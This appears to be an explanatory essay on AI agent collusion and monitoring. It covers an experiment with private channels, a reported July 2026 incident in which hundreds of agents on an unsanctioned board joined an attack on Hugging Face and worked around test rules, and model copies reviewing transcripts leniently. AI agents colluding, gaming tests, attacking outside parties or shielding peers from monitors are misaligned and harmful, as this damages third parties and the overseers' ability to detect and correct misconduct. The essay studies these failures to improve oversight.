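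The main experiment gave two agents a private channel that the others couldn't read. In one condition, the agents received only ordinary cooperative instructions, and the researchers call any collusion there "unprompted". In the other, the pair was prompted to maximise its own combined reward. The researchers compared each condition with a control in which everyone used one public channel.

The researchers measured collusion in both actions and messages. For actions, they calculated each agent's regret, meaning how much more reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. They then subtracted the pair's average regret from the other agents' average regret to get the pair's advantage, which rises when the pair does well compared with the rest. For messages, GPT-5.4 scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

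| Change from the control | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most of the models show some tendency to collude without prompting. The count in the table only weakly supports this. If the private channel had no effect, about half of the models would still score above zero by chance, and 11 or more of the 19 would do so about a third of the time. The result for prompted pairs is much stronger, since 15 or more would score above zero by chance only about 1% of the time.

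A private channel also lets two agents communicate more, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy. Two honest colleagues with an extra way to talk might divide their work better. In the paper's example of an unprompted message, one agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the other take a different one to avoid duplicating work. A developer would probably want agents to do that. In the prompted example, by contrast, one agent proposes steering the rest of the team towards the heavy work so that the pair can avoid it.

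What agents wrote was a poor guide to their actions. Some made plans to collude but often didn't carry them out, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, changes in the pair's advantage correlated with changes in the collusion score at −0.24 under ordinary instructions and −0.14 when the prompt told agents to favour the pair. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. A monitor that reads only the conversation could flag harmless pairs and miss harmful ones.

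Most of the experiments used teams built from a single model, so the colluding agents were usually copies of each other. But the study doesn't compare these teams with mixed ones, so it doesn't show whether copies collude more. It also doesn't test whether agents would report collusion, since no agent had the job of catching the colluding pair. The researchers tried two countermeasures, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims, and both reduced collusion significantly.

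### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many copies took part in misconduct they had recognised as wrong. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

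METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Roughly 500 of all the agents on the board never joined, but some of them may have been inactive at the time rather than refusing. At least one agent refused to take part after reasoning that the activity was malicious.

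METR reports that the agents that joined generally realised the activity was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They went ahead because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat on the test, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. They had already taken the first of the two steps to an alarm, judging the act to be bad, so a better detector wouldn't have solved the problem.

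Some agents held back for their own benefit. One agent that was close to submitting its work cancelled a risky experiment after estimating that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own task. This resembles the weighing of gains and losses that the silence condition assumes, although the agent was deciding whether to take a risk, not whether to report anyone. Other agents accepted similar risks to help the group.

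The agents also had established ways to object, by calling for a hold or vetoing a plan, but METR describes these mainly as tools for managing shared resources and keeping agents from interfering with one another's work. They didn't always work even for that. One agent announced a plan with higher stakes than usual, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when nobody replied.

In METR's timeline, the first warning that reached people came from a side effect of the agents' activity. On July 4, before the attack, their heavy use of an internal system caused an outage, which led OpenAI to open a security investigation the next day. OpenAI cleared the earlier messages and restarted its tests on July 7, and agents were communicating again by July 8.

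This is worrying evidence about how copies treat misconduct by their peers, but it isn't a test of monitoring, because nobody had asked these agents to watch one another. They could also talk freely, so they didn't need a focal point to coordinate. They shared an immediate interest too, because many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR relays one researcher's suggestion that training the agents to collaborate in some situations could have contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined, so an agent didn't need to share weights with most of the group to take part.

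The investigation itself came closer to untrusted monitoring. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long for people to read in full, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. When a transcript came from a GPT-5.6 Sol agent, the reviewer was a copy of that agent. METR found that the reviewer often sided uncritically with the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an agent gave a malicious change a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewer's account did not plainly call this deceptive. METR needed a stricter assessment, but when it had another instance look again, that instance was more lenient. It replied that the earlier review might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

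METR had no specific evidence that either reviewer was intentionally misleading, but says it can't rule this out, partly because reading about agents that colluded might have made collusion more salient to the reviewers. It also thinks different prompts could partly fix the problems with its reviewers, which suggests poor judgement played a large part. However, a monitor that had chosen to protect other agents might also behave better under a prompt that made leniency harder to defend.

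### Copies with opposed instructions

Copies don't have to take the same side just because they share weights. In every self-play game, some copies try to expose others because their instructions tell them to. The Claude models that Wang and colleagues tested also flagged many of their own quoted lies when asked directly.

In *COLOSSEUM*, telling two agents to favour themselves raised the number of models whose conversations looked clearly more collusive from 2 to 15. Instructions to report misconduct might reduce collusion to a similar degree, though *COLOSSEUM* didn't include this test. If every copy knows that monitors have such instructions, the instructions could also make reporting the focal point, because an agent would have less reason to expect a monitor to stay silent.

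But a copy that plays a villager can easily follow its instructions, because it has no aim that conflicts with voting against the mafioso. A misaligned monitor would have to act against its own aims to follow an instruction to report another copy.

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to complete their tasks in one permitted way and were told that other approaches would fail. They discussed this rule extensively and put great effort into getting around it, because it conflicted with a strong drive to pass the test. A monitor could likewise disregard its instructions in favor of a different aim.
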